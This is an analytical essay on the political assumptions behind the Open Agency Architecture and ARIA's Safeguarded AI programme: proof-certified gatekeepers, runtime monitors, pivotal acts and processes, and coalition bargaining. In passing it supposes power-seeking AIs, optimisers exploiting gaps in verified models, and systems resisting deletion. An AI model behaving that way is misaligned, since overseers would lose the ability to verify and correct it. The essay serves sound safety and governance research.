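# Who would deploy verified AI, and why would states agree? The political assumptions of the Open Agency Architecture and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

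## What are the Open Agency Architecture and Safeguarded AI?

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a proposal for building powerful AI systems that may act only after a proof, based on a mathematical model of the world, shows that their actions will stay within agreed limits. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as "davidad", published it as a draft in December 2022. Safeguarded AI is the research programme that grew out of the proposal. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, launched the programme in 2024 with a four-year budget of £59 million and Dalrymple as director.

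*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), which ARIA calls the programme's thesis, begins its case for the programme with the limits of two methods that developers use to test a model before release. In an evaluation, developers put a finite list of questions to the model, sample its answers and estimate how often they are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst output they can. Both methods can find problems, but finding none gives little assurance, because users will later write prompts that nobody tried and wrap the model in software that calls it repeatedly in combinations that nobody tested. Dalrymple wants a guarantee that holds for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones, whereas a test covers only a sample.

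### How a proof-based system would work

Running an electricity grid is one of the applications Dalrymple had in mind. Balancing supply and demand on Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/23, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), so even a small improvement would be worth a lot. Suppose the operator wants an AI controller to decide, minute by minute, which power stations run and when the batteries charge. Dalrymple calls the procedure that stands between such a controller and the real grid a "gatekeeper".

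The work starts with a world model, a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world behaves. For the grid, it would cover how demand changes through the day, how fast a gas turbine can raise its output, and what happens to neighbouring lines when one line fails. AI systems would draft much of the model from scientific papers, spreadsheets and measurements. Teams of experts would audit the result, so the modelling language has to be readable by people as well as precise enough for proofs.

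The model represents uncertainty in two ways. Where the operator has good data, about cold evenings for instance, the model uses probabilities. For some events, such as a deliberate attack on a substation, nobody can give a reliable probability, so the model includes a range of possibilities and the proof has to hold for the worst of them. Economists call this second kind Knightian uncertainty.

Next, the people whom the controller could affect settle on a specification, a formal statement of what it must not do or must achieve. Dalrymple's own example is an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have come to no harm had the controller done nothing. Leaving out that comparison with inaction, a specification for the grid might take this form:

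For every model *m* in *M* and every starting condition *C* in *I*: P(harm within a day, given *m*, *C* and the controller) ≤ *p*

Here *M* is the set of models that the Knightian uncertainty leaves open, *I* is the family of starting conditions, and *p* is the risk that the stakeholders will accept, say one in a million. The words "for every" distinguish this from a test, which checks only some cases.

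An AI system then searches jointly for a controller that does the job well (a "policy" in machine learning) and a proof certificate, which is evidence that the controller meets the specification. One of the many kinds of certificate Dalrymple lists, built from a "supermartingale", shows why the idea is attractive. The AI looks for a function *B* that assigns a non-negative number to each state of the grid. *B* must be at most a millionth in every permitted starting state and at least 1 in every state that counts as harm. While the controller runs, the expected value of *B* must never rise from one step to the next, even in the worst case the model allows. Because *B* cannot rise on average, it will seldom climb from a millionth to 1, and a standard inequality in probability theory caps the chance at one in a million. Finding *B* may take an enormous search, but checking it requires only confirming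 those conditions, not knowing how the AI found it.

A small program, simple enough for people to verify by hand, checks the certificate. The AI that searched for the certificate can be a black box, even an unreliable one, because a bad certificate should fail the check. If the certificate fails, the checker returns an error message or a counterexample, and the search resumes with that added to the training data. If it passes, the stakeholders still decide whether to deploy the controller on the grid.

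The gatekeeper remains active during operation. Dalrymple's design includes a monitor that compares incoming data with the world model to detect when the real grid stops behaving like the modelled one. It also includes a backup controller that takes over when the system can no longer verify the main one. The backup performs less well but satisfies the specification in a wider range of situations.

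The word "proof" slightly overstates what the programme requires. After feedback on the first version of the thesis, Dalrymple widened the programme to admit guarantees that are only asymptotically correct, provided that they are accompanied by adversarial training. Such an estimate approaches the right answer as the computation grows, but may not give a firm limit on the error when the computation stops. The strongest standard on the list was still a sound upper bound with a certificate, which not every guarantee under consideration would have met.

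### What the proof covers

A certificate shows that the controller is safe within the model. Whether the real grid is equally safe depends on how accurate the model is, which no checker can establish. If the modellers left out a fault that makes two supposedly independent lines fail together, the one-in-a-million bound can be mathematically valid and the real grid can still black out. Dalrymple made a similar point in TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024), a news report on the launch. He said that verification can rule out vulnerabilities only given assumptions about how far and how fast an attacker can interfere with the physical system.

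The specification is the other weak point, since a controller can satisfy it fully and still cause a kind of harm that nobody thought to rule out. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, observes in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, that as proof search grows, trust concentrates in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. She therefore treats human auditing as a research problem in its own right.

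The optimistic view has a precedent in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that put formally verified software into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Ammann reports that the verified components withstood sustained attack by red teams, which is good evidence that proofs can hold up against an adversary. But this evidence comes from software, where engineers know the rules of the system because they wrote them. Ammann also concedes that the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. A grid is harder to verify than an operating-system kernel, and a society is harder still.

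### The two hypotheses behind the OAA

The OAA applies the same procedure to something much closer to a whole society. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, is the fullest plain-language account, and Dalrymple proofread it. In it, humans and near-human-level AI systems first build a formal model of the world and of people's basic requirements. They then train a policy inside that model, verify it, and examine it with more conventional safety methods, such as red-teaming and attempts to interpret the network's inner workings. Once in use, this high-level policy directs narrower AI agents, each trained for one task. The policy and the agents all have time limits, perhaps a week for the policy and a minute for an agent below it. The name comes from the researcher Eric Drexler's "open agency" model. With its many people and inspectable parts, the arrangement is more like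 an agency, in the sense of an organisation, than a single agent.

The Open Agency Architecture's stated purpose is to "ethically end the acute risk period", the time during which some actor could cause a global catastrophe by building or misusing powerful AI. The plan lets the stakeholders choose the means, which its supporters call a pivotal process.

The approach depends mainly on two hypotheses. The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that people can build a world model that they still understand and that is accurate enough for a system that behaves safely in the model to behave safely in reality. The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is that there are requirements that humans can understand, that a system can feasibly meet, and that would make an existential catastrophe unlikely if the system met them.

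The second hypothesis does not require anyone to write down the whole of human values. Dalrymple's analogy, as Kolly and Segerie relate it, is that a listener who knows nothing about music can still protect his hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. Dalrymple hoped for requirements that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody found a better solution. Kolly and Segerie reply that a system with so much influence might stay in place for decades, and that a partial list of requirements would then be risky to depend on.

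The first hypothesis requires a very broad model. The modellers could leave out physics more fundamental than quantum chemistry, arguably because a verified system would avoid risky physics experiments. They would still have to model chemistry, biology, engineering and some unknown share of human civilisation, each at its own scale and with its own theories. Kolly and Segerie knew of no simulation, of any size, that had used the worst-case mathematics the plan requires, and they repeat a claim that only three people in the world fully understood it. Dalrymple agreed that the model would be among humanity's largest scientific projects but expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, an estimate that deserves little weight because nobody had yet run a small version.

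ARIA's programme had a far smaller goal. By its end, it was meant to demonstrate the gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain, such as grid balancing, supply chains or clinical trials, and show that the verified system could outperform existing practice. The 2024 thesis still included the larger ambition, but as a hope about what would follow if the demonstration convinced people.

### What ARIA is, and whose plan this is

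ARIA spends public money, but its theses are not statements of British policy. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* created ARIA as a separate legal body that is not "the servant or agent of the Crown". The Act lists its functions as conducting research, developing and exploiting scientific knowledge, and sharing that knowledge, or paying others to do these things. These functions do not include regulating AI companies or making commitments on behalf of the state.

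Ministers have some control over ARIA. The Secretary of State provides grants and can attach conditions to them, appoints the chair, and can give the agency binding directions on grounds of national security. Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA within ten years of the Act, and after that they would need the approval of both Houses of Parliament. Under the *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) between the agency and its sponsoring ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), decisions on the portfolio of research programmes rest with "ARIA, not ministers".

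ARIA gives its programme directors wide freedom to define a programme and change its course. Dalrymple wrote the 2024 thesis, and ARIA presented it for constructive feedback. In it, he expresses a hope for international collaborations "pioneered by the UK". No British government has committed to building or deploying a gatekeeper for the world's AI.

### From the first draft to the second thesis

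The plan has changed enough since 2022 that it matters when a claim about it was made. Dalrymple's draft of December 2022 was short and technical, and many readers struggled with it. Kolly and Segerie published an explanation of it in April 2023. Dalrymple then took the idea to ARIA, where the first version of his thesis appeared in February 2024. The programme launched publicly on 11 April, the date of TNW's report. By then he had stopped using "Open Agency Architecture" as a proper name and thought the thesis had largely replaced the draft, though he still considered Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture in the general sense.

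In May 2024 Dalrymple and many co-authors, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI". The paper describes the gatekeeper as one of a wider family of methods and sets out the scale of verification levels that the revised thesis uses.

The programme changed course in November 2025. ARIA had been about to choose a team to develop the machine learning side of the gatekeeper, with £18 million set aside for the work, but it stopped the selection. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI was improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without ARIA's help. He later moved to an advisory role, and Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from before its launch, succeeded him.

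Ammann's version of the thesis, dated May 2026, directs the programme's money to open-source tools for modelling and verification, with cybersecurity as the first application. It replaces the hope of an international consensus on gatekeepers with the aim of societal resilience, which means making software, hardware and infrastructure harder to attack or break. Ammann judges such a consensus less likely to come in time. The programme ends in late 2027.

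In all these versions, a certificate covers only the verified system, and better mathematics would not change that. In 2024 Dalrymple asked that specifications during the programme concentrate on harm arising from within the verified system itself. The grid operator's certificate protects the public from the grid operator's own controller, but not from a more powerful system that a company elsewhere trains, proves nothing about and loses control of. A verified AI can reduce that danger only if somebody uses it to deal with unverified systems, or if the builders of those systems agree to hold back. The political questions are therefore who would deploy it, for what task, and why a rival with a faster and cheaper alternative would wait.

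## What would the verified system be used to do?

The argument over how to stop unverified systems is older than Dalrymple's plan. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that one safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with at least a human range of abilities, does not protect the world if a rival can build an unsafe one some months later. He concluded that the first group to have an AGI would need to perform a "pivotal act", something powerful enough to prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. His standard example was to burn all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He did not believe a gentler act would be enough, because he thought an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop everyone else.

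Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agreed that humanity needed to change course but objected to leaving the change to one actor. His *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) describes a pivotal act as a single world-changing act by one agent-like entity, such as a person, an institution or an AI system. In a pivotal process, many institutions bring about the same outcome piece by piece. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices emits electromagnetic pulses to shut down any computers that appear to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one lab imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several companies designed the devices and several states installed them in their own jurisdictions.

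In Critch's account, the harm begins long before anybody acts. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he imagined running a lab that plans to hack, sabotage or threaten every other AGI project until it stops. Such a lab has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions stop wanting to work with it, and as it grows its own staff begin to distrust one another. Employees leave and talk, so rivals hear of the plan. The rivals fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, so they hurry to reach AGI first and take more risks. Critch had no case to test these predictions on, since by his own account none of the successful labs held such a plan. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it requires only that rivals believe the lab intends to act.

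Critch wanted humanity to be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet, but he did not want AGI developers to plan it. He argued that a lab that reaches a surprising capability can demonstrate it to influential outsiders who had thought it impossible, and they can then help to regulate. One commenter replied that people who favour pivotal acts are mostly pessimistic about this step. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations does not help if they have no way to make the UN care. Yudkowsky was also thinking of rivals six months or a year behind, and a process spread over dozens of governments could easily take longer. Critch conceded that the coordination might fail, and claimed only that a distributed process was safer and more practical to attempt.

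Yudkowsky responded in the comments on the second essay by asking who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. Another commenter wondered whether the system would fire on China or Russia if it suspected a rogue AI there. Sharing the work among many actors may ease the fear that one lab will seize control, but a state that never joined still faces coercion by the group.

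### What the 2022 draft proposed to deploy

Dalrymple, writing as davidad in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), wanted a system that would help end the acute risk period without creating catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. He had described the dangers in *AI Neorealism* as misuse, where an AI helps people destroy the world or permanently take it over, and power-seeking, where an AI does so on its own account. He thought even a system that only answers questions could enable such misuse, so watching for runaway agents would not be a sufficient defence. In a comment beneath the draft, he called what he had in mind an "anti-AGI defensive" AI.

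A footnote gives the best idea of the scale. In the draft, a safe future is one in which a list of measurable features of the world all stay close to zero. Each feature *f* equals 0 when nobody crosses a particular line and falls below 0 when somebody does, so 0 is the best possible score. The footnote makes an exception for an initial period in which the system "is building planetary-scale infrastructure". During that period, only the difference the system itself makes would count, which one could write roughly as:

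*f*(the world with the system acting) − *f*(the world had it not acted)

Once the infrastructure is in place, the score would presumably cover the state of the features, whoever caused it. The system would then have to stop other people and other AIs from hurting anyone, a much bigger job than the grid controller's, which is only to avoid causing harm itself. It would need sensors and some means of intervening almost everywhere. Dalrymple does not describe the infrastructure.

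He is clearer about the lines, most of which are boundaries around people and groups. Kolly and Segerie report that he wanted to express them with a statistical idea, the Markov blanket. A system's Markov blanket is the set of variables through which its inside and outside affect each other. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by studying the outside. For a human body, the blanket would include the skin, the airways and the senses. A bullet or a virus breaks through it from outside, whereas a tumour grows within. Dalrymple therefore expected that the system could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics but probably not of cancer, because a cure would have to cross the boundary. He also wanted a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everybody to keep at least their previous standard of living. He was optimistic about finding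 such requirements largely because of theoretical work on boundaries by Critch and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant.

The specification would also include the task. Kolly and Segerie give two examples of what the stakeholders might choose, "nanobots everywhere" and "a very persuasive chatbot", but do not explain how either would end the acute risk period. Perhaps the nanobots would disable dangerous hardware, and the chatbot would talk people out of building it. Both are hard to reconcile with the boundaries. A nanobot that entered a data centre without permission would cross the data centre owner's boundary, and a chatbot persuasive enough to change the course of history might well cross its listeners' boundaries. The specification would need to distinguish formally between persuasion and manipulation.

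Kolly and Segerie give the high-level policy a time limit of one week, but Dalrymple suggests in the draft that the founding coalition might choose "some number of decades", weighing the harm of locking in its choices for that long against the time researchers need to solve a more ambitious form of alignment. In both cases, the reward in training turns negative after the deadline, so a well-trained system shuts itself down. Dalrymple described this as a shutdown timer, not a shutdown button. Kolly and Segerie say that people could delete the high-level policy and start again, but they are considering malfunctions caused by bugs, not a system that resists deletion. A mistake in the specification might be survivable if the system runs for only a week, but over thirty years people would need the deletion procedure to work.

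Kolly and Segerie call the whole undertaking a pivotal process, which is right about the decision, since many parties would negotiate the requirements and approve the deployment (the next section discusses how). But Critch's definition also allows the single actor to be an AI system, and here one high-level policy would direct everything that followed the decision. He preferred a process partly because it "doesn't change the whole world at once". Planetary-scale infrastructure under one verified policy might do that, even if narrow agents carried out the individual tasks and every stakeholder had signed the specification.

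### The defensive turn of 2024

By 2024 Dalrymple was writing for a public funding agency, and he had changed the order of events so that his ARIA thesis started with products. He hoped that a successful demonstration, for instance on the electricity grid, would produce a scientific consensus that AI with quantitative guarantees was a workable route to superhuman capability in managing physical systems. Defence came later, as "one eventual application". In under 15 years, verified systems would protect humanity from future rogue AIs well enough to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

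Dalrymple now writes of building up "civilisational resilience" to reduce humanity's vulnerability, and does not mention the nanobots, the chatbot or the planetary infrastructure. A commenter on Critch's first essay had suggested something similar two years earlier. The commenter thought a leading project with a safe AGI might protect people with vaccines, deterrence and better ways of reaching agreements, without shutting anybody down. But the commenter also noted that safety takes time and money, so a less careful project might overtake the safe one before it finished building these defences.

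The technical parts of the thesis keep the old goal of ending the acute risk period. The caption to its game-theoretic diagram describes a lengthy process of doing so, and the appendix assumes that the players will use safe designs to do it as soon as possible. But Dalrymple no longer described how those designs would achieve it. This has some political advantage. If Critch is right that an intention to disable other people's hardware frightens rivals into racing, then a plan to harden one's own infrastructure should frighten them less. But it also gives critics much less to evaluate. They can ask whether nanobots would work, but "resilience" could cover anything from software patches to a worldwide monitoring system.

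Dalrymple's account of what follows success had also changed. In the 2022 draft, the verified system gives researchers time to work on alignment. In the thesis, once the defences are good enough, it becomes safe "to unleash the full potential of superhuman AI agents", and the model in the appendix assumes that the economic restriction on AI ends at that point. The thesis covers this in a single clause, but the standard is demanding, because the defences would then have to hold against agents not restricted to verified systems, and presumably against stronger ones each year.

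Neither the draft nor the thesis specifies what the system would do when it found a rogue AI. Dalrymple does not say whether the system could act on computers in a country that refused to take part, how much remaining risk would be acceptable, or how anyone would know the acute risk period was over.

### A test case: engineered pathogens

Working through one task makes it easier to judge how much is missing. Suppose the members want to stop engineered pathogens, which a misused AI might help somebody design. This is a fair example because Dalrymple counted pandemics among the threats that boundary constraints could address, and lists infectious disease epidemiology in the thesis as a possible application, with metagenomics as a source of data. Metagenomics means sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, instead of testing for one known germ.

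To stop a biological attack, the system would first have to detect it by sequencing samples from sewers, hospitals and airports more or less continuously and identifying dangerous genomes that nobody has seen before. Early on, it could warn DNA synthesis companies to refuse suspicious orders. After a release, it would have to trace the spread, advise on quarantine and ventilation, and help to design a vaccine and get it manufactured within weeks.

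There are two quite different things the members could ask it to prove. One is that the defence itself does little harm, for example that it seldom shuts down a city on a false alarm. This resembles the grid certificate and might be feasible. The other is that the defence works. Adapting the specification for the grid, one might write:

For every attack *a* in *A*: P(more than *N* deaths within a year, given *a* and the defence) ≤ *p*

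Whether a defence passes depends on *A*, the set of attacks that the modellers allow for. If *A* contains every chemically possible pathogen, released anywhere and in any quantity, then probably no defence will pass. If it contains only variants of known viruses, a defence may pass easily and then fail against the attack that actually occurs. A commenter who tried to summarise Dalrymple's draft found the same difficulty at the centre of the mathematics. The set of possible worlds has to be wide enough that a hostile AI cannot exploit what it leaves out, yet narrow enough that some usable policy still satisfies the theorem. The commenter thought that if this can be done, a toy example ought to exist. Dalrymple apparently agreed and planned to demonstrate one.

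Pathogen defence would make a poor first project by the standards of the thesis. Dalrymple wanted early applications in which scientists already agree on the basics, measurements are not too hard to make, and small differences in starting conditions do not make prediction unreliable. An engineered virus might meet none of these criteria, because its biology is new, its maker is trying to hide it, and the course of an outbreak can depend on whom the first few patients meet. Pathogen defence would therefore have to wait until verified systems had matured, and an engineered virus might appear before then.

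A smaller problem is how to apply the boundary constraints. Stopping a virus before it reaches anyone respects them, but a vaccine enters the body and a quarantine confines people. Read strictly, the constraints would let the system offer a vaccine but leave governments to decide on any further measures, such as quarantine, which is probably what most people would want anyway.

The system would also need access to sewers owned by utilities and cities, patient data held by hospitals and health ministries, and DNA orders held by private companies in many countries. A member state's government can require this access by law within its territory. In a state that has not joined, the system has no access unless somebody there agrees, so a laboratory in that state could prepare an attack undetected.

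Partial coverage is still worth having. A country that samples the waste water of arriving aircraft will learn something about outbreaks elsewhere, and a vaccine protects its own citizens whether or not the neighbours cooperate. A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* proposed that the less technical ability a group has, the more political ability it needs, and the reverse. With very fast vaccines, the members could do without many of the permissions. Shutting down a rogue AI is different, because someone has to reach the computers, wherever they are, by agreement or by force. Pathogen defence would also close only one of the routes to catastrophe. An attacker with a capable AI could turn to power grids, financial systems or weapons, and each of those needs its own model, specification and consents.

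The need for secrecy also conflicts with the need for audits. The members are supposed to trust the certificate because they can audit the model behind it, and in the thesis Dalrymple wants the modelling tools to be open and free to use. But a detailed model of which pathogens would defeat the defence would also help anyone planning an attack. He recognised this kind of danger in the programme's machine-learning work, which he warned would "substantially facilitate AI misuse" if it succeeded, and he wanted that work done in a secure environment with safeguards against leaks. He does not explain how states that distrust one another could all inspect a model that is too dangerous to publish.

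### Could a provably safe system do enough?

The dangerous part of the pathogen defence is the one that invents new medicines, because a system that can do that can probably also design molecules that kill people. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, had made a more general version of this argument to Drexler, which a commenter quoted beneath Dalrymple's draft. Soares argued that if developers split an AI into separate services, either no part is intelligent enough to matter, or one part has enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem.

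Dalrymple accepted the second possibility. He replied that the planner is the powerful part, and that formal specifications and model-checking keep it directed at the agreed objective. A commenter still warned that proposals like this one risk playing "shell games" with whatever produces the large effects on the world. Dalrymple answered that he expected the world model mostly to consolidate science that people already understand, so the superhuman ingenuity would go into engineering, which happens in the planning stage.

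Dalrymple is open about the capability, but somebody still has to contain it. The commenter who summarised the draft pointed out that anything able to find such a policy also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. The search rewards whatever passes the check, so if the formal model has a gap that lets a harmful plan through, a strong enough search may well find it, even without any intent to deceive. As partial protection, Dalrymple planned for separate AI services to look for events that the model allows but that would astonish an expert, or for futures that meet every requirement but that people would hate. These searches should find many of the gaps that humans can recognise once they see them. The draft contains no experiment to show how many gaps would remain.

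Dalrymple also believed that if one of his hypotheses was false, people would find out before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is convincing for the hypothesis about proofs, since the members would deploy nothing if the search failed to produce a certificate, but much weaker for the hypothesis about the world model, since a flawed model can still yield a valid certificate.

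In 2024, a reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's explanation had the opposite worry, that a system restricted in this way could not do very much. The reviewer asked how one would build a highly efficient factory that makes robots and prove that it was safe. Even if the machinery inside the factory were certified, the robots would do most of their good or harm after they left, in kitchens and warehouses that the factory's model does not contain. The same difficulty applies to software that people run on their own computers, and to almost any manufactured object. The reviewer considered a provably safe robot factory quite implausible, but also about the least that an AI would have to manage to be useful.

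Dalrymple did not answer the objection in that discussion. The reviewer mentions a private disagreement about whether AI systems from before mid-2024 could run a Tesla factory for a year, with no human help, at more than a tenth of normal productivity. Dalrymple was more optimistic, but that disagreement was about AI's capabilities, not the reviewer's doubt about what can be proved. The objection is most serious for the 2022 draft, because planetary-scale infrastructure requires many factories. It is less serious for the 2024 thesis, in which a verified controller for a grid or a supply chain is valuable without making anything new. However, those modest systems would together have to provide a defence against rogue AI, which also requires manufacturing sensors, filters and vaccines. People could do that work in the ordinary way, but more slowly.

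Dalrymple called the plan a compromise, or for optimists a contingency plan, and never claimed that the arrangement would be permanent. In the comments on his draft, he wrote that he would prefer AIs that people could trust as virtuous moral agents, but feared that nobody would work out how to build them before AGI arrived. He thought humanity would eventually need a more ambitious way of teaching AI what people value, or it would waste most of what the future could offer.

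The reviewer instead took the plan to be a stable end state, because it gave no safe way to automate research on AI safety. Both readings can be true. If verified systems cannot do the remaining research, people have to do it at human speed while the stopgap holds, which may be why Dalrymple thought of a time limit in decades. Over such a period, the first coalition's choices about boundaries, minimum living standards and permitted interventions would apply to many people born after it made them.

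## Who would belong to the coalition, and how would it decide?

Dalrymple wanted others besides the builders of a verified system to help choose its goals. He wrote much of the annex to Kolly and Segerie's explanation, and in its governance section he proposes a coalition whose members each submit their own goals and even their own models of the world. Software called the "bargaining solver" would then pick a policy that balances their interests. He offered this as a way to govern the deployment of a transformative AI, and acknowledged that it did not directly address the research leading up to such an AI.

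Language models would first help each member state what it wants in the formal language of the world model. A version-control system, like those used for code, would record who approved or rejected each edit. Developers would then train several policies and estimate how good each one is for every member. A policy would be dropped if another is better for at least one member and worse for none. The solver would pick from the remaining policies, which economists call the Pareto frontier. Members could still ask for further checks, and Dalrymple expected at least one of them to want some insight into the network's inner workings, whatever the proof showed.

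He thought the arrangement would make leaders more willing to join a coalition, because they could see how it would govern the result. In his view, governments could also defend the rules as fair and in the public interest, as well as safe. He hoped early versions would help members divide research money and computing power, which would give the coalition some practice on smaller decisions.

His model for the organisation was the International Space Station, in which many countries and companies take part, rather than the Manhattan Project. This was partly because the architecture has many separate components, and he guessed that the skills needed to build them were spread fairly evenly across the AI labs, so no single lab would be its natural owner. But the space station's partners also depend on one another physically, since the Russian section has provided propulsion and the American section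 much of the electricity. Because AI components are software, a member that obtained copies of all of them could leave and carry on alone.

### Labs first, then states

The annex includes a four-stage roadmap for the fastest case. Researchers would do the academic work and build small demonstrations in the third quarter of 2023, and AI companies would start their own projects in the fourth. In late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028, the companies would formally agree to increase their investment in the architecture together. An international consortium to build the full system would follow by 2029, with talks starting in 2024. According to the roadmap, people who favour rapid progress would feel that the plan was slowing them down if it took any longer than that.

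The roadmap calls the labs' agreement "the critical thing". To get it, the organisers would need respected supporters inside the companies, a public position paper signed by "legendary names", and introductions to the chief executives. They would be trying to persuade a few dozen people, without involving parliaments or voters. There is a practical case for starting with the labs, because they have the models and the engineers. The request is also fairly modest, since a lab could spend more on the architecture without giving up any of its other work.

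However, the roadmap also requires the organisers to work out the bargaining mechanism before the labs commit, so the rules for sharing influence would exist, at least in draft, before the consortium of states did. Governments could ask for changes, but they would be amending a procedure that companies had already accepted.

### How a bargain would divide the benefits

The annex does not name a bargaining formula. Turan, Collins and colleagues, a group that included Dalrymple and Segerie, proposed one in May 2023 in a roadmap for a small prototype. They favoured Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash. It depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. The solver looks for the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

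(A's share − A's disagreement point) × (B's share − B's disagreement point)

Suppose, for illustration, that A and B are dividing a value of 1 and will race to build unrestricted AI if they cannot agree. Each expects 0.28 from the race, the figure Dalrymple's thesis gives in its appendix for a race between equals. Racing would give them 0.56 in total, so an agreement creates an extra 0.44. The formula divides that equally, and each party gets 0.28 + 0.22 = 0.50.

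Now suppose that A has better chips and more researchers, so that A expects 0.45 from a race and B only 0.10. The extra value is 0.45 and each party gets half of it, so A receives 0.675 and B receives 0.325. Both do better than they would by racing, but A keeps much of the advantage it had in the race. This is hard to reconcile with Dalrymple's promise of fairness. In the same appendix, he assumes that a safe design would be "multilateralist", so that the party who loses the race to build it still gets at least 99% of what the winner gets, whereas B gets less than half of what A gets in this example.

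The formula also rewards preparation for a race. If B spends a year building data centres and raises its disagreement point from 0.10 to 0.20, its share rises from 0.325 to 0.375. A can recover the loss by sabotaging the data centres until B's disagreement point returns to 0.10, or by getting the solver to overestimate A's own disagreement point by 0.10. Announcing this rule in advance might therefore speed up the competition that the coalition was meant to end.

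Letting members bring their own world models adds another difficulty. If A and B each believe they would probably win a race, and each expects 0.60 from it, no division of 1 can satisfy both because their expectations add up to 1.20. The solver could use a shared estimate, but then at least one party would have to accept a forecast of its own defeat that it does not believe.

According to Turan and colleagues, Dalrymple's own code for two players replaces the race with "Random Dictator" as the disagreement point, meaning that a random draw decides which party gets to choose for both. In the illustration, each party would have an even chance of taking everything, so each would expect 0.50 and they would agree on an equal split, however strong either was in a race. A would still accept this, because it expects only 0.45 from racing. But if A expected 0.60 from a race, it would have no reason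 to stay. The coalition's formula can therefore ignore differences in power only until the strongest member would rather leave.

Most real choices are also harder to divide than a sum of money. In the pathogen defence, one member might want the system to read hospital records directly, while another wants a health ministry to approve each request. Turan and colleagues explain that when no compromise between the options exists, the solver should choose among lotteries, listing the options on the Pareto frontier and calculating a probability for each, perhaps 60% for direct access and 40% for approval. This is mathematically sound and may be acceptable for an annual research budget. But a government would find it much harder to tell its citizens that it had lost a draw over a system meant to run for decades.

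### Who counts as a stakeholder?

Kolly and Segerie describe the approach as a political bargain that replaces "outer alignment", the problem of giving an AI a goal that captures what people want. They doubt the bargain would be easy. They ask whether the stakeholders would be countries, companies, religions, ethnic groups or generations, including people not yet born. They also ask who would represent each stakeholder, how much weight each would have, and how anyone would measure what each stands to gain or lose.

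The choice of stakeholders can change the result even if nobody's interests change. Suppose that in the unequal race, B persuades the coalition to treat two of its provinces as separate members, each with a disagreement point of 0.05. The extra value is still 0.45, but three parties share it, so each gets 0.15. A's share falls from 0.675 to 0.60, and the two provinces together get 0.40 instead of 0.325. With Nash bargaining, countries would have good reason to argue over whether the European Union has one seat or twenty-seven, and whether a company has a seat alongside the government that regulates it.

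Future generations are a harder case, because they cannot race, threaten to leave or correct someone who misrepresents them. If the coalition gives them a seat, whoever occupies it gains a large share of influence. If it does not, their interests count only as much as the current members care about them.

Under Nash bargaining, a stakeholder cannot gain influence just by claiming to care more than everyone else, because multiplying all of its scores by ten, including its disagreement point, does not change which agreement wins. The coalition could also give members different weights. To reach an equal split in the unequal example, it would have to give B eight-ninths of the weight, so that B receives 0.40 of the extra 0.45. But A would have to consent to the weights, and the formula does not determine what they should be.

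Dalrymple admitted this, writing that imposing the architecture would not be enough and that its supporters would also have to say something substantive about who gets to be "high-bargaining-power stakeholders". He suggested citizens' assemblies and elected representatives. These are reasonable ways for a democracy to choose its delegation, but they do not determine how much influence India should have compared with Belgium, or who should speak for people whose government allows no elections.

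Turan and colleagues describe in more detail how members of the public might take part. A participant would say which features of a decision matter to them, and the software would propose a way to measure each one. For fairness, it might suggest the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The participant would then move sliders to set the importance of each feature and see at once how the ranking of the options changed. However, human representatives would first decide which questions and options were up for negotiation, and participants could not use the sliders to restore an option the representatives had left out.

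Kolly and Segerie hoped that most stakeholders would put human survival first, and that the search for loopholes in the specification would also expose harmful demands. Both hopes are plausible for the worst demands. Most members would recognise and oppose a demand that would kill millions, but a clause that slowly makes one region dependent on another might look like an ordinary concession. In a later review, one of them still considered the plan more ethical and democratic than other ways of performing a pivotal act, but regretted that nobody had built a toy version in two years. If the values are to be democratic, people need a simpler way to judge the plan than reading a technical paper.

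### The British institution and its gate

ARIA could not create an international coalition, so its programme began with a single organisation. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple planned to put the machine learning work in one institution, ideally in the United Kingdom, with excellent cybersecurity and money from at least one other funder. A "diverse board" would decide what to publish or release, with the sole mission of ensuring that AI's expected benefits to humanity substantially exceed its risks. The institution could form partnerships with companies and governments elsewhere if they served that mission.

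This is closer to the Manhattan Project than the annex had been. Staff would sign strict non-disclosure agreements, and the institution would keep most of its patentable inventions as trade secrets. Dalrymple wanted this secrecy because the results would help people who wanted to misuse AI. But he kept the modelling language and the proof checker open to everybody, because he hoped that many countries would eventually cooperate by using them to check one another's systems. Outsiders could inspect these tools but would have to trust the institution about the most powerful AI.

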